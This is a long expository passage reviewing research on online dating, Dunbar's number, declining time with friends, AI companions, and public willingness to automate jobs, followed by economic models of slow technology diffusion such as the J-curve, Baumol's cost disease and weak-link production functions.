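When landline telephones spread through the United States in the early twentieth century, people mostly used them to call relatives and friends they already had. *Disintermediating your friends* (Rosenfeld, Thomas and Hausen, 2019) reviews research suggesting that later communication tools also tended to make contact easier without changing who talked to whom. Online dating is the main exception, because it has largely replaced introductions by friends and relatives. Still, couples who meet online are fairly similar to other couples. People seem to have about as many friends as before but spend less time with them in person.

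### How couples meet

Rosenfeld and his co-authors asked national samples of American adults in 2009 and 2017 how they had met their partners, and sorted the answers by the year the couples met, back to 1940. Hardly any heterosexual couples met online before 1995, when graphical web browsers were new. About 22 percent of those who met in 2009 did so online, as did 39 percent of those who met in 2017. Meeting online became more common than meeting through friends around 2013. About 65 percent of same-sex couples who met in 2017 met online.

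Kowal, Sorokowski and colleagues (2025), in *Meeting partners online is related to lower relationship satisfaction and love*, summarise the shift for heterosexual couples. The figures are percentages, and they add up to more than 100 because a couple can belong in several rows:

| How they met | Mid-twentieth century | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Online | 0 | 39 |
| Through friends | 30 | 20 |
| Through family | 27 | 7 |
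| At school | 24 | 5 |
| In a bar or restaurant | 13 | 27 |
| Through or as neighbours | 12 | 3 |
| At church | 9 | 4 |
| At work | 8 | 11 |

The rise after 2010 in the share of couples who met in bars came entirely from couples who found each other online and then had their first date in a bar. Without those couples, the share has been falling since 1995.

Family, church, school and the neighbourhood had been declining as ways to meet a partner since 1940, so the internet did not start that trend. But it does seem to have displaced friends as a way to meet one. Of the couples in the 2017 survey who met online, 89 percent had been complete strangers, rather than, for instance, friends of friends on Facebook. Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest that people like having more choice, and may prefer to keep their dating lives from their mothers.

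Kowal and colleagues report newer figures from a 2024 survey in 50 countries. By 2023, they found, the online share had reached 50 percent in the United States and 29 percent across all the countries. The American figure is shaky, because the survey averaged only about 130 partnered people per country, and few of them would have met their partners in 2023. The survey company also recruited everyone online.

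These shares leave out people who did not find a partner. *Singleness and The Pandemic Dating Recession* (Rosenfeld, 2025) reports that the share of American adults who were single rose from 18.9 percent in 2017 to 24.3 percent in 2022. Most of the increase seems to have come from people having trouble starting relationships during the pandemic, and the share had not fallen back by the time bars and offices reopened.

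### Whether the couples last

New relationships are much more likely to end than older ones, however they began. This makes couples who met online look fragile in a simple comparison, because on average they have been together for less time. Rosenfeld (2017), in *Marriage, Choice, and Couplehood in the Age of the Internet*, followed American couples from 2009 to 2015 and found that those who had met online had about two and a half times the odds of breaking up. At the start, they had been together for 4.4 years on average, compared with 19.1 years for the other couples.

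Rosenfeld therefore compared couples who had all met in 1995 or later. Of those who met offline, 7.3 percent broke up each year. After adjustment for age, length of relationship and other differences, the rate for those who met online was 7.0 percent. The study would probably have detected odds of breaking up that were 1.5 times as high, but it could easily have missed a smaller difference. It also covers only couples who had met by early 2009, before Tinder existed.

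*The Rise of Online Dating and Heterogamous Marriages* (Hwang, de Paula and Yang, 2026) used people's full dating histories to compare relationships that the same person had begun online and offline. This controls for lasting differences between people who use dating apps and people who do not. The paper also found no clear difference in how soon the online and offline relationships ended.

Kowal and colleagues found that people who met their partners online were slightly less satisfied with their relationships, averaging 4.20 on a five-point scale against 4.28 for everyone else. They call the differences in satisfaction and love small to moderate, which seems too strong for a satisfaction gap of 0.08 points. The gap may also partly reflect differences in personality or in how long people had been looking for a partner.

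None of these comparisons would show whether dating sites break up couples who met offline. If a husband who met his wife offline leaves her for someone he found on a website, their marriage still counts as an offline one that ended. Ershov, Fong and Yildirim (2026) looked for such effects across American counties in *What Happens When Dating Goes Online?*. From 2002 to 2013, when people used dating websites on computers, a 1 percent rise in use led to 0.5 percent more divorces the following year. From 2017 to 2023, when they used phone apps, the same rise led to 0.33 percent fewer divorces and 0.40 percent fewer marriages.

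Their explanation is that both generations of technology made searching easier, which encourages people to hold out for someone better. Websites with long questionnaires also gave married people a good idea of who else was available. Apps offered more candidates but less information about each, so users searched a lot but matched less often.

Counties with many single people have more online dating and fewer marriages for reasons unrelated to technology. Ershov and colleagues tried to correct for this by predicting each county's use of online dating from its use in counties 20 to 100 kilometres away, since people there appear on the same apps. But neighbouring counties also share job markets and housing costs, which affect marriage. Hwang and colleagues describe a study by Jung and Lusher that found almost the reverse for Tinder, with more divorce and no change in marriage. The effect on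 marriages as a whole is therefore still unknown.

### How alike the partners are

Friends and relatives tend to introduce people to others like themselves, so meeting strangers online might produce more mixed couples. It might also produce fewer, by letting people search for exactly the background they want.

*Online Exogamy Reconsidered* (Thomas 2019) uses the 2009 and 2017 surveys and controls for the diversity of each person's area. Couples who met online were more likely to differ in race, religion and whether they had a degree, but were closer in age and no more likely to disagree about politics. Thomas estimates that meeting online directly caused only a small part of the recent rise in mixed couples.

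The design of a dating app seems to affect whether people marry someone of their own race. Tinder has no filter for race, and Hwang and colleagues found that an increase of one standard deviation in its popularity, measured by internet searches, lowered the share of same-race marriages by 0.9 percentage points. Match.com and Zoosk, which let at least some users filter by race, raised it by 0.5 points. In thinly populated areas, people who strongly preferred a partner of their own race were more likely to find one online if they used the filter.

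Ershov and colleagues instead found that more use of dating apps slightly increased the share of same-race couples. They studied later years, and their single measure for all apps would hide differences like the one between Tinder and Match.com. *How couples meet and assortative mating in Canada* reports that couples who met online were more likely to differ in schooling in several Western countries, but less likely to in South Korea.

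### A limit of 150 relationships

In 1992 the psychologist Robin Dunbar reported that primates with a relatively large neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, live in larger groups. Extending this pattern to humans gives a group of about 150. Dunbar hypothesized that people can maintain only about this many relationships, because each one takes time and the memory to keep track of the person.

One social media post can reach hundreds of people, so if time were the main limit on the size of people's networks, those networks should have grown. Dunbar (2016), in *Do online social media cut through the constraints that limit the size*, tested this with two British surveys and found that people had about as many Facebook friends as earlier studies had found in offline networks. The 3,375 people surveyed averaged 169 Facebook friends, according to the 2020 review *Structure and function in human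 and primate social networks*. In one survey, people also counted their closer friends, and these inner circles were no larger than usual.

*Testing Propositions Derived from Twitter Studies* found that the number of replies Twitter users sent to each friend rose with their number of friends up to about 87, then declined. An earlier study put the turning point at about 80. The number of people a user mentions levelled off at 35 to 40 in earlier work but at 71 in the new sample. There seems to be a limit to how many people users can attend to, but its size depends heavily on what researchers count.

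In *'Dunbar's number' deconstructed*, Lindenfors, Wartel and Lind (2021) repeated the original calculation with newer data and several statistical methods. Some methods gave average group sizes of 69 to 109, with 95 percent intervals running from 4 to 520. Others gave averages of 16 to 42, with intervals from 2 to 336. They concluded that nobody can derive a limit for humans from primate brains in this way.

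That is a serious objection to the theory, but some evidence for the number does not depend on monkeys. Researchers have counted human networks directly, and the 2020 review lists averages of 153.5 for Christmas card lists, 134 for mobile phone calls in Europe and 250 for e-mail. The mean of all its averages is about 154. This is the best defence of Dunbar's number, but it is not very strong, because the averages range from 78 to 250 and a Christmas card list measures something quite different from an e-mail account.

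The finding that social media did not enlarge people's networks can be true even if Dunbar is wrong about the brain, because limited time alone might explain it. Americans spent about 35 minutes a day socialising in 2025. If they divided that time equally among 150 people and saw them one at a time, each person would get less than an hour and a half a year. *Interactions between neural representations of the social and spatial environment* adds that people mostly use their phones to contact those who live nearby and whom they already see regularly. The Facebook test also has a weakness, since a person can have 169 Facebook friends and have lost touch with most of them.

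### Less time together

The 35 minutes in 2025 were down from 47 in 2003. Both figures include time with family as well as friends, but they leave out dinner or a football match with friends, which the survey counts as eating or sport. A fuller measure uses the diaries' record of who else was present. *In-person social isolation in the age of smartphones* explains that interviewers did not ask who was present during work before 2010, so comparisons going back to 2003 have to leave out colleagues.

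Americans seem to feel a lack of time with friends more than a lack of friends. In a 2022 survey by *The American Friendship Project*, 76 percent were satisfied with how many friends they had, but only 58 percent were satisfied with how much time they spent with them.

Time on games and leisure computing has grown as socialising has shrunk, so phones and computers are an obvious possible cause. But early fears about the internet turned out to be exaggerated. In the mid-1990s, Robert Kraut and colleagues gave computers to 93 families in Pittsburgh who were going online for the first time. Over the next year or two, those who used the internet more talked less with their families and became lonelier and more depressed. A follow-up study found that most of these differences had disappeared after another year. Rosenfeld, who describes both studies, points out that other researchers have cited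 the first more than twice as often as the second.

Experiments that pay people to leave social media give better evidence about cause. Allcott and colleagues found that people who gave up Facebook spent more time socialising offline. Such experiments could still underestimate the total effect, because someone who puts her phone away for a month cannot meet friends who are at home on theirs. She might see them far more often if everyone gave up their phones at once, but that would require solving a coordination problem.

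*Socializing Alone* (2026) explores a slower process, in which people who can find like-minded company online let their local ties weaken. The pandemic, smaller households and an ageing population may also have reduced time with friends, and no study cited here separates their effects from those of phones. Phones probably account for some of the lost time, but how much is unknown.

Less time together has not made everyone lonelier. *Have Middle-Aged and Older Americans Become Lonelier?* found that loneliness in these age groups fell between 1998 and 2018. *National trends in loneliness and social isolation in older adults* found no significant change in Sweden from 1992 to 2021. Neither study covers young people, whose social lives probably depend most on their phones.

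### AI companions

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 survey in which about three quarters of American teenagers had used an AI companion and more than half used one at least a few times a month. Using a companion doesn't necessarily mean having a relationship with it. Even among people who stayed on Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, 42 percent described the chatbot as a supportive companion, nearly as many described it as a tool or assistant, and fewer than 4 percent called it a romantic partner.

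Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who used chatbots more intensively at the second survey spent less time with other people in person, and those who spent less time with others had lower well-being. But the researchers measured chatbot use and time with others in the same survey, so they cannot tell which came first. People with few friends may turn to chatbots. Also, more than 60 percent of the original users did not take part in the follow-up.

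*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a randomised trial, in which the comparison isn't skewed by who chooses to use a companion. In the trial, 183 people either chatted with an AI companion every day for 21 days or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or on relationships with other people. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. But three weeks may be too short for a companion to displace a friend, and people assigned to use one may not resemble those who seek one out.

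The largest of these trials, reported in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), instead blocked 625 regular ChatGPT users from AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Most used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and only 3 percent of their conversations were about relationships or personal reflection. Even so, the two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group by 0.10 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 46th percentile for loneliness. The two-week group also reported seeing more people in person. Mood and general well-being did not clearly change.

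Some participants said they had asked relatives for recipes or discussed ideas with colleagues when they could not ask ChatGPT. If this explains the result, an assistant can reduce human contact without acting as a friend, much as dating apps took over the introductions that friends used to make. But only 8 percent of the two-week group's answers mentioned turning to people instead, and 42 percent described little or no change in their social lives.

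Participants knew whether they were giving up AI for two weeks, and they reported their own loneliness. Those who completed the two weeks without AI earned an $80 bonus, compared with less than $6 for the one-day group. Before the trial ended, 26 percent of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14 percent of the two-week group. Two weeks after access returned, the groups' loneliness still differed by 0.16 standard deviations, even though the ChatGPT records that participants shared showed no clear difference in use. If AI had been keeping people apart, the difference should have shrunk as they went back to it, unless two weeks was long enough for them to form new habits.

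## Why these parts of life changed so little

In all seven cases something changed a great deal, though seldom what forecasters expected. The table's last column gives the strongest evidence against the cause listed beside it, or against the claim that little changed.

| Case | Forecast or common belief | What stayed about the same | What changed underneath | Best-supported cause | Strongest contrary evidence |
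|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housework | Appliances would save a family 18.5 hours a week | Housewives' total, about 52 hours a week until 1965 | More washing and errands, less cooking and sewing | Rising standards | Women's housework fell by almost 12 hours a week between 1965 and 2005 |
| Care | Robots would make up for Japan's missing care workers | People still do the lifting, washing and minding | Parents spend more hours on children; some nursing homes use bed sensors | For old people, physical tasks; for children, partly competition for college places | Canadian mothers without degrees added hours too, without that competition |
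| Working week | Fifteen hours by 2030 | Paid work per American: 24.5 hours a week in 1930, 23 in 2005 | Women do more paid work, men and teenagers less | People took most of the gain as income | German workers' annual hours fell by 20 percent between 1985 and 2024 |
| Classroom | Film would replace textbooks within ten years | One teacher, one class, a timetable | Many pupils work on computers | Most pupils make an effort only when a teacher expects it | Helpers who sat with pupils barely raised their use of an AI tutor |
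| Commuting and office work | Staff would work from "electronic cottages" | About an hour's travel a day; office attendance until 2020 | Cities spread; Americans now spend a quarter of paid days at home | Norms and coordination, and ignorance of how well home working would go | Ctrip's home workers did well while most of their colleagues were in the office |
| Sleep | Light and screens cut sleep by one or two hours | Total sleep, to within an hour in most records | Later bedtimes | The body's need for sleep, and fixed rising times | Averages in non-industrial groups run from 5.3 to 7.9 hours |
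| Relationships | Social media would enlarge people's circles | About 150 contacts on average | Couples meet online; friends spend less time together | Limited time and attention | 39 percent of heterosexual couples who met in 2017 met online |

The hours people spent on housework, paid work and sleep stayed stable, as did the way schools and offices were arranged and the number of friends people had. These are different kinds of stability, so one cause is unlikely to explain them all.

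### Seven causes and what they predict

Seven causes recur across the cases, and some cases have several. Japanese nursing homes, for example, kept their carers because robots could not wash people, staff wanted to use their own hands, and the law sets minimum staffing. With seven causes to choose from, a historian can explain almost any outcome afterwards. The causes become useful once they lead to different predictions about what happens when technology improves.

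Families with washing machines washed far more clothes, so rising standards kept up the hours spent on laundry. As long as each load needs somebody's time, a better machine saves time only until people raise their standards again. If a machine also sorted, ironed, folded and put away the clothes, a family could wash many more loads without spending more time on laundry.

The working week changed little partly for the same reason. People used most of their productivity gains to buy more things rather than work less, and they can keep doing so as long as employers will pay for an extra hour of their work.

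When parents compete for a fixed number of college places, any effort they save goes back into the competition. Better tools should therefore lead parents to put in more effort, most of all where places are scarcest.

In some activities, people want another person's presence for its own sake. Many children practise algebra because a teacher will notice if they don't, and two friends who meet for a walk want each other's company. People would turn down a machine as a substitute even if it were free, so more capable machines should make little difference to these activities.

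Machines that don't change the body should leave biological limits in place. The need for sleep is the clearest example, though a safe drug that replaced two hours of sleep would reduce it. The number of friends a person can keep up with may be another such limit, if memory or attention sets it.

When social norms or coordination problems keep an activity from changing, we should expect it to stay the same for a long time and then change suddenly. Video calls improved for years but did little to empty offices until a pandemic emptied them in weeks. Better technology can still matter, because a large enough gain makes it worthwhile for one person to switch alone. In the office model, a worker who saves more than $40 by staying at home will do so even if all her colleagues go in.

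Countries that use the same machines should still differ where their laws and professional rules differ, as they do with paid holidays. Where a rule prevents change, more capable machines have no effect until someone changes the rule, although they give people a reason to ask for that.

Other tasks stayed with people only because no machine could do them at an affordable price. Housewives in 1950 could buy a machine to wash a shirt but not one to fold it. These tasks should change soon after a capable machine becomes cheap.

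### Activities that changed fast

If these causes kept activities from changing, they should be missing or weak in activities that changed quickly. Making clothes at home is a good test because the same households also did laundry. Between the 1920s and the mid-1960s, the time American housewives spent on clothing, including laundry, fell from about eleven and a half hours a week to seven, while laundry alone stayed at roughly six. The totals and the laundry figures come from different studies, but subtracting one from the other gives a rough estimate, which suggests that sewing and mending fell from more than five hours a week to less than one.

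Standards probably rose for clothing too, since cheap clothes let people own more of them, but factory workers spent the time making the extra clothes. The factory sold a finished dress, whereas the washing machine still needed someone to run it. A family could also buy a dress without waiting for the neighbours to do the same. Offering a finished service was not always enough, though, since commercial laundries also did the whole job and still lost it to the home washing machine.

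Before the phonograph, people who wanted music needed somebody to play it. Recordings and radio then took over most everyday listening, and around 1930 sound films put cinema orchestras out of work. The wish for a human presence protected the musicians whom audiences came to see. But cinema audiences had come for the film, and at home people mostly wanted a tune, which a record could provide.

E-mail and text messages replaced most personal letters within about a generation. Switching to e-mail required some coordination, because an address is no use until the other person has one, but two friends could switch by themselves and keep writing letters to everybody else. By contrast, an office worker who is the only one to stay at home misses what all her colleagues are doing.

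Hardly any American homes had a television at the end of the Second World War, but most had one by 1960. By 2003, people aged 15 and over watched for 2.6 hours a day, about half of their leisure time. Viewing time has barely changed since, while games and leisure computing have taken up more time. Watching television requires no skill and no cooperation from other people, and one household's viewing doesn't leave less for others. Of the seven causes, only the length of the day clearly limited television, because people had to give up something else to watch it.

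People who think daily life did change radically cite screens as their main evidence. In 2011 the economist Paul Krugman pointed out that the people who owned his kitchen in 1957 had lived much as he did, while those of 1918 had lived very differently. Noahpinion's *How technology has already changed the world in my lifetime* replies that the kitchen is the wrong place to look, because since 1990 people have stopped getting lost, become able to look up nearly anything, and started meeting their partners through apps.

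This is a fair criticism of any list of cases that leaves out leisure, but one of the post's figures is too high. The post puts Americans' social media use at more than six hours a day in 2018, which is more than all their leisure time in the diaries. The figure probably covers all digital media, including use at work and during other activities. The example of getting lost does fit the pattern well, because a phone does the whole job of finding the way and a driver can use it without anyone else's agreement.

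Paid jobs show a similar split. Sigelman (2025), in *How the Internet Rewired Work*, argues that computers and the internet cut jobs built around one routine task, such as meter reading, and changed the tasks within most other jobs. The number of payroll clerks fell by 70 percent between 1970 and 1980, although the census reclassified occupations in 1980, which may exaggerate the drop. Accountants kept their jobs because bookkeeping was only part of their work, and they moved on to tax strategy and advice.

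Cooking fits this pattern less neatly. Restaurants and ready meals can replace home cooking entirely, any family can buy them, and no law prevents it. Yet Americans spent a third more time cooking in 2025 than in 2003. Perhaps they like it, as the farm wives of the 1920s did. So the absence of obstacles makes fast change possible but does not guarantee it. The contrast group also has the same weakness as the seven cases, because its activities were chosen as examples after they had changed.

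### Jobs that Americans would close to AI

The wish for a human presence is the hardest cause to observe, because people have rarely had the chance to refuse a machine that could do the job well. Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School therefore asked people to imagine such a machine. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* summarises their survey of 2,357 American adults, which covered 940 occupations.

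*Morally Repugnant AI?* (Downes, Cranefield and Wu, 2026) describes a study in which each person read short official descriptions of ten occupations and said whether AI, with its current abilities, should assist the workers or take over their core tasks. They then answered again, imagining that AI could outperform humans in the job at a much lower cost. A majority supported automation in 30 percent of occupations given AI's current abilities, and in 58 percent given the imagined AI.

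Objections to AI about accuracy, reliability, speed and cost tend to fade as its performance improves. These were the main objections to using it for the work of clerks, transport planners and data entry keyers. For cashiers and conveyor operators, people's willingness to accept AI already exceeded its ability to do the work.

Friis and Riley measured the other kind of objection by asking people how much they agreed, from 1 to 7, with seven statements, such as that a job should stay off-limits to machines however advanced they become. They averaged each person's answers and counted an occupation as morally repugnant to automate if its average was clearly above the midpoint of 4. About 12 percent of occupations remained off-limits even to the better and cheaper AI. They include clergy, childcare workers and therapists, and mostly involve care, emotional work, public speaking or spiritual leadership.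 Roughly another 30 percent lacked majority support for automation but were not firmly ruled out.

The 12 percent figure is less precise than it looks because each occupation received only about 25 ratings. With so few, a job ended up clearly above the midpoint only if it provoked strong and consistent objections, and a larger survey might move many of the undecided jobs to one side or the other. The rise from 30 to 58 percent may also be too large, because people answered the two questions one after the other, which made it obvious that the second AI was supposed to be more acceptable.

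An occupation may be too large a unit for studying where people resist AI. Downes and colleagues asked academics and communications staff which tasks they gave to AI. One lecturer would use it to get the key points for a lecture but not to write the whole lecture, because it would then no longer be her own contribution. People who want to keep therapists human might likewise let AI write up the notes. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) found that people mostly wanted partial automation in areas of daily life. Those who trusted AI more wanted more automation, by about half a point on a five-point scale for each extra point of trust. If trust grows as AI performs better, some of the reluctance to automate should fade.

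### What people choose when the machine is good

People's survey answers about AI can differ from how they spend their own money. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 Americans the first part of a short story that GPT-4 had written in the style of the novelist Jason Brown. They told half the participants that AI had written it and led the rest to believe that Brown had. Those who knew about the AI rated the story 0.28 standard deviations lower and found it less authentic and more predictable.

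Abel and Johnson then asked how much of a 50-cent bonus readers would give up, and how many minutes they would spend typing out text, to read the ending. The two groups' offers were within 0.2 cents and a few seconds of each other. Even among the 37 percent who said they would pay more for human writing, the label made no clear difference to offers. But everyone had already read half the story and may have wanted to know how it ended, so the experiment is weaker evidence of whether people would pick up an AI novel in a shop.

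Buyers of stock images have chosen AI images over ones made by people. Waikar (2025), in *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose*, reports a study by Samuel Goldberg and Tai Lam of an online marketplace that began to allow labelled AI images in December 2022. They compared parts of the site that allowed AI images with parts that did not. Total sales rose by 39 percent, while purchases of images made without AI fell. The label did not protect human artists, and someone who needs a picture for a pamphlet has little reason to care who made it.

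Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* describes a field experiment with 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs. About 80 percent of those who could choose took an AI interviewer over a human one, even though job interviews seem personal. The AI was available at any hour, which may explain much of its appeal, and applicants may also have expected fairer treatment. People still made the hiring decisions.

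The most direct challenge to Friis and Riley's findings comes from research on emotional support, since therapy is among the jobs people want closed to AI. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people to recall an emotional experience and choose whether to discuss it with an AI or a human stranger. In three samples, between 63 and 76 percent chose the AI, mainly because they expected less judgment from it. In two of the samples, the researchers then randomly assigned people a partner for a five-minute conversation. Afterwards, 70 percent of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose AI next time, compared with 46 percent of those who had talked to a person. Talking to the AI also shifted the preferences of people who had originally asked for a human.

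Shi and colleagues also worked with OpenAI on a 28-day trial in which people talked to ChatGPT every day. In the group that discussed personal matters, the share willing to choose AI for such conversations rose from 32 to 43 percent, while the share willing to choose a human fell from 83 to 72 percent (people could pick both). Neither share changed much among those who discussed impersonal topics, so the shift seems to have come from the personal conversations. The final analysis included only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled, and the researchers recorded whom people said they would choose without checking whom they turned to.

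But in the four studies reported in *The AI Empathy Choice Paradox*, people chose to receive empathy from a human about 60 percent of the time, even though they rated the AI's messages higher. Shi and colleagues suggest that people worry more about a stranger's judgment in a conversation than in a single exchange. Even after a month of personal conversations with ChatGPT, far more people would choose a human than an AI.

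In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas predicts that the wish for human involvement will shape much of the economy, as spending shifts to a "relational sector" of goods and services whose value depends on who provides them. His experiments, as Fortune (2026) describes them, found that people would pay roughly twice as much for the same product when they learned that some others could not buy it. AI involvement greatly reduced this premium, because people assumed that anyone could copy what an AI had made. The result supports a market for human-made goods, but it is better evidence of competition for scarce things than of a wish for company, since someone who buys a painting because few people can have one might never meet the painter.

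Friis and Riley's respondents were also judging what society should allow, whereas the people in these experiments were choosing for themselves. Someone can use a chatbot for therapy and still vote to require therapists to be human. If enough people do that, licensing laws based on their objections could remain long after their own habits have changed.

### What an abler machine removes

More capable machines remove physical obstacles and complaints about accuracy, speed and cost. They can also stop rising standards from taking up people's time if they do the whole job, as the clothing factory did. Of the seven cases, housework and the heavy parts of caring for old people are therefore the most exposed to better machines, and past machines, which did only part of the work, are a poor guide to how these tasks might change.

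More capable machines would not change the body's need for sleep or the number of places at elite colleges. Norms and laws would also remain, but people would give up more by keeping them, so firms might change their habits sooner and voters might ask for different laws. The working week is harder to classify because it depends on how much employers will still pay for an hour of human work.

The least certain question is how much people would still want a human presence. That wish did little to help sellers of stock images, and it weakened among people who had talked to an AI about their own lives. Researchers could measure it better by giving people access to both a free, capable AI and a human teacher, carer or counsellor, and recording which one they went to over several years. The human would have to be as easy to reach as the AI, because otherwise people might choose the AI only because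 the human had no appointments available.

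## What the cases imply for models of economic growth and diffusion

Economists have two broad explanations for why a powerful technology might change an economy slowly. There may be a delay while firms reorganise to benefit from the technology. Or there may be a ceiling, because some necessary work stays slow and limits total output however good the machines get. The statistics can look the same either way in the early decades, but a ceiling remains after firms have reorganised, until somebody finds a faster way to do the slow work.

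Working from home looks like a case of delayed adoption, since Ctrip's staff got 13 percent more done at home about ten years before most offices tried it. Lifting and washing frail people in Japanese nursing homes looks more like a limit on what technology can change. Laundry fits neither description, because a housewife who washes several times as many clothes in the same six hours a week has become far more productive. Growth models measure output, so stable hours are weak evidence of slow growth.

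### Rebuilding the factory

The best-known example of delay comes from the economic historian Paul David. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), he compared the disappointing productivity figures of the computer age with those of 1900, when electric motors still supplied only about 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories.

In a steam-powered factory, one engine drove all the machines through shafts and belts. Owners built several storeys high to keep the machines close to the engine, and they had to turn the whole system even to run one machine. With a separate motor on each machine, they could use a lighter single-storey building, arrange the machines in the order of the work, and stop one section for repairs while the rest ran. But they could get most of these savings only by building a new factory.

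A factory owner whose old steam plant still worked well had good reason to delay switching to electricity. Suppose his steam plant is paid off and costs $8,000 a year to run. An electric plant would cost $5,000 a year to run plus $4,000 a year in loan repayments, so he would lose $1,000 a year by switching. Once the old plant wears out, a new steam plant would add $2,000 a year in repayments, making steam $10,000 a year and electricity, at $9,000, the cheaper choice.

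David thought that electrification gained real momentum only after 1914–17, when power from central stations became cheaper. He linked about half of the speed-up in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s to the spread of electric motors. Rinehart (2026), who drew on David's work in testimony to the US Senate, dated the end of the transition to the 1940s.

The same explanation is harder to apply to housework. Women's hours fell sharply only after 1965, but a family could plug in a washing machine without rebuilding the house, and nobody has shown what reorganisation had to happen first.

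Software doesn't need a new building either, but adapting it to a particular task can have a large fixed cost. *AI and Scale* (2026) models this for computer vision, where a firm must pay to train a system before using it. Big firms can spread that cost over more work. In the model's projection, automation by computer vision reaches only 23 percent of firms by 2035, but those firms employ 60 percent of workers. A household is smaller than almost any firm, so machines that are expensive to adapt to each home would probably reach households last.

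### The productivity J-curve

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argue that statistics make the early years of a new technology look worse than they are. Firms have to train workers and redesign their procedures, and the accounts include the cost of this work but not the value of what it produces.

A hypothetical firm employs 100 people, each of whom makes $1,000 worth of goods a week. It buys an AI system and moves ten people to redesigning its procedures. Statisticians now record $90,000 of weekly output from the same 100 people, a fall of 10 percent. The new procedures have lasting value, but the accounts leave them out, although they would include an office if the ten were building one instead. When the redesign is finished, the ten go back to making goods, and the firm's weekly output rises to $120,000.

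Measured output per worker has risen by a third since the low point. The true gain is 20 percent, and part of that is a return on the new procedures, which statisticians never recorded as capital. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs steeply, roughly in a J shape.

Syverson (2026) reports that for earlier technologies the dip could last well over a decade and the accumulated error could exceed 10 percent of productivity. He thinks it is too early to say where AI is on the curve. American output per hour grew about 1.5 percent a year in the 2010s and has grown about 2.2 percent a year since mid-2022. The acceleration began when investment in AI was still small, so AI probably did not start it but may be contributing now.

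Some evidence suggests that reorganisation matters for AI. *Canaries in the Gold Mine* (Babina, He and Jiang, 2026) traces firms' gains from AI to jobs that build knowledge of how to run the particular firm. Building such knowledge is the kind of investment that the J-curve assumes.

The J-curve is hard to refute from productivity figures alone, because slow growth can count as the dip and fast growth as the climb. A proper test needs a separate measure of what firms spend on reorganising. The curve also cannot explain why test scores in Peru did not improve in the years after the laptops arrived. Researchers measured the scores directly, so no error in the national accounts could hide a gain.

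### Baumol's cost disease

In the 1960s the economists William Baumol and William Bowen studied why orchestras and theatres were always short of money. A string quartet needs four players for as long as the piece lasts, just as it did in Beethoven's time. But musicians' pay has to rise roughly in line with wages elsewhere, or the musicians would take other jobs. The price of a concert therefore rises relative to the price of goods that factories make faster every year, an effect economists call the cost disease. The same explanation applies to any service whose output per hour grows slowly.

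Suppose an hour's work produces one shirt, and an hour-long concert takes four hours of work, ignoring rehearsals. The concert costs as much as four shirts. If shirt-makers become ten times as productive and everyone earns the same wage, the concert costs as much as 40 shirts. People can still afford it, because an hour's pay still buys a quarter of the concert and now buys ten shirts instead of one.

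The cost disease can also slow the growth of the whole economy. Imagine that people always want four shirts for every concert, and that they have 100 hours of work to divide between the two:

| Shirts per hour of work | Hours spent on shirts | Hours spent on concerts | Shirts | Concerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 12.5 |
| 10 | 9.1 | 90.9 | 90.9 | 22.7 |
| 100 | 1 | 99 | 99 | 24.8 |

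The first tenfold improvement in shirt-making productivity raises output by 82 percent, mostly because it frees people to play music. The second raises output by only 9 percent, because hardly anyone still makes shirts. If people would accept more shirts in place of concerts, output would keep growing faster.

William Nordhaus tested these ideas in *Baumol's Diseases* (2008), using data on American industries from 1948 to 2001. Industries with slow productivity growth had rising relative prices, as Baumol predicted, and their real output fell relative to other industries. They also came to make up a larger share of the economy, which reduced overall productivity growth.

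The weak point in this test is that nobody has a good measure of the output of services such as law and hospital care. Where statisticians estimate output from hours worked, productivity looks flat even when it changes, which could make some industries appear to improve more slowly than they do. This is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because the comparison also includes industries whose output is fairly easy to count.

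Rising service prices can change how households live. As wages rose, servants became more expensive, and families bought machines and did the housework themselves. A service with the cost disease can therefore move from the paid economy to unpaid work at home instead of taking up more of the economy.

### The weak-link production function

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply a similar idea to tasks within the economy. They treat output as a combination of many tasks, all of them necessary:

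*Y* = [*Y*₁^((σ−1)/σ) + *Y*₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …]^(σ/(σ−1))

*Y* is total output, *Y*₁ and *Y*₂ are the amounts of each task, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is less than one. When σ is 0.5, the formula becomes much simpler:

*Y* = 1 / (1/*Y*₁ + 1/*Y*₂ + …)

With two tasks at a level of 2 each, total output is 1/(½ + ½) = 1. Raising one task to 4 increases the total to 1.33, and raising it to 1,000 increases the total to just under 2. No further increase in that task can push the total above 2, because the other task has become the weak link.

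Machines or people can do each task, and firms use whichever is cheaper:

*Y*ᵢ = *k*ᵢ × machines + *l*ᵢ × workers

Here *k*ᵢ and *l*ᵢ are the amounts of task *i* that one machine and one worker can do. A firm switches to machines when they can do the task for the same cost as workers, so it gains only after the switch, because machines keep improving much faster than people do.

Jones and Tonetti then work out what would happen if machines could do some tasks in unlimited amounts. If those tasks now earn a share *s* of all income, output is multiplied by

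[1/(1 − *s*)]^(σ/(1−σ)).

With σ at 0.5, the exponent is 1. Software earns about 2 percent of income, so unlimited software would multiply output by 1/0.98, a gain of about 2 percent. Tasks worth half the economy would multiply it by 1/0.5, which doubles it. Other elasticities give very different gains:

| Tasks with unlimited output | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
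| Software (2% of the economy) | 0.5% | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
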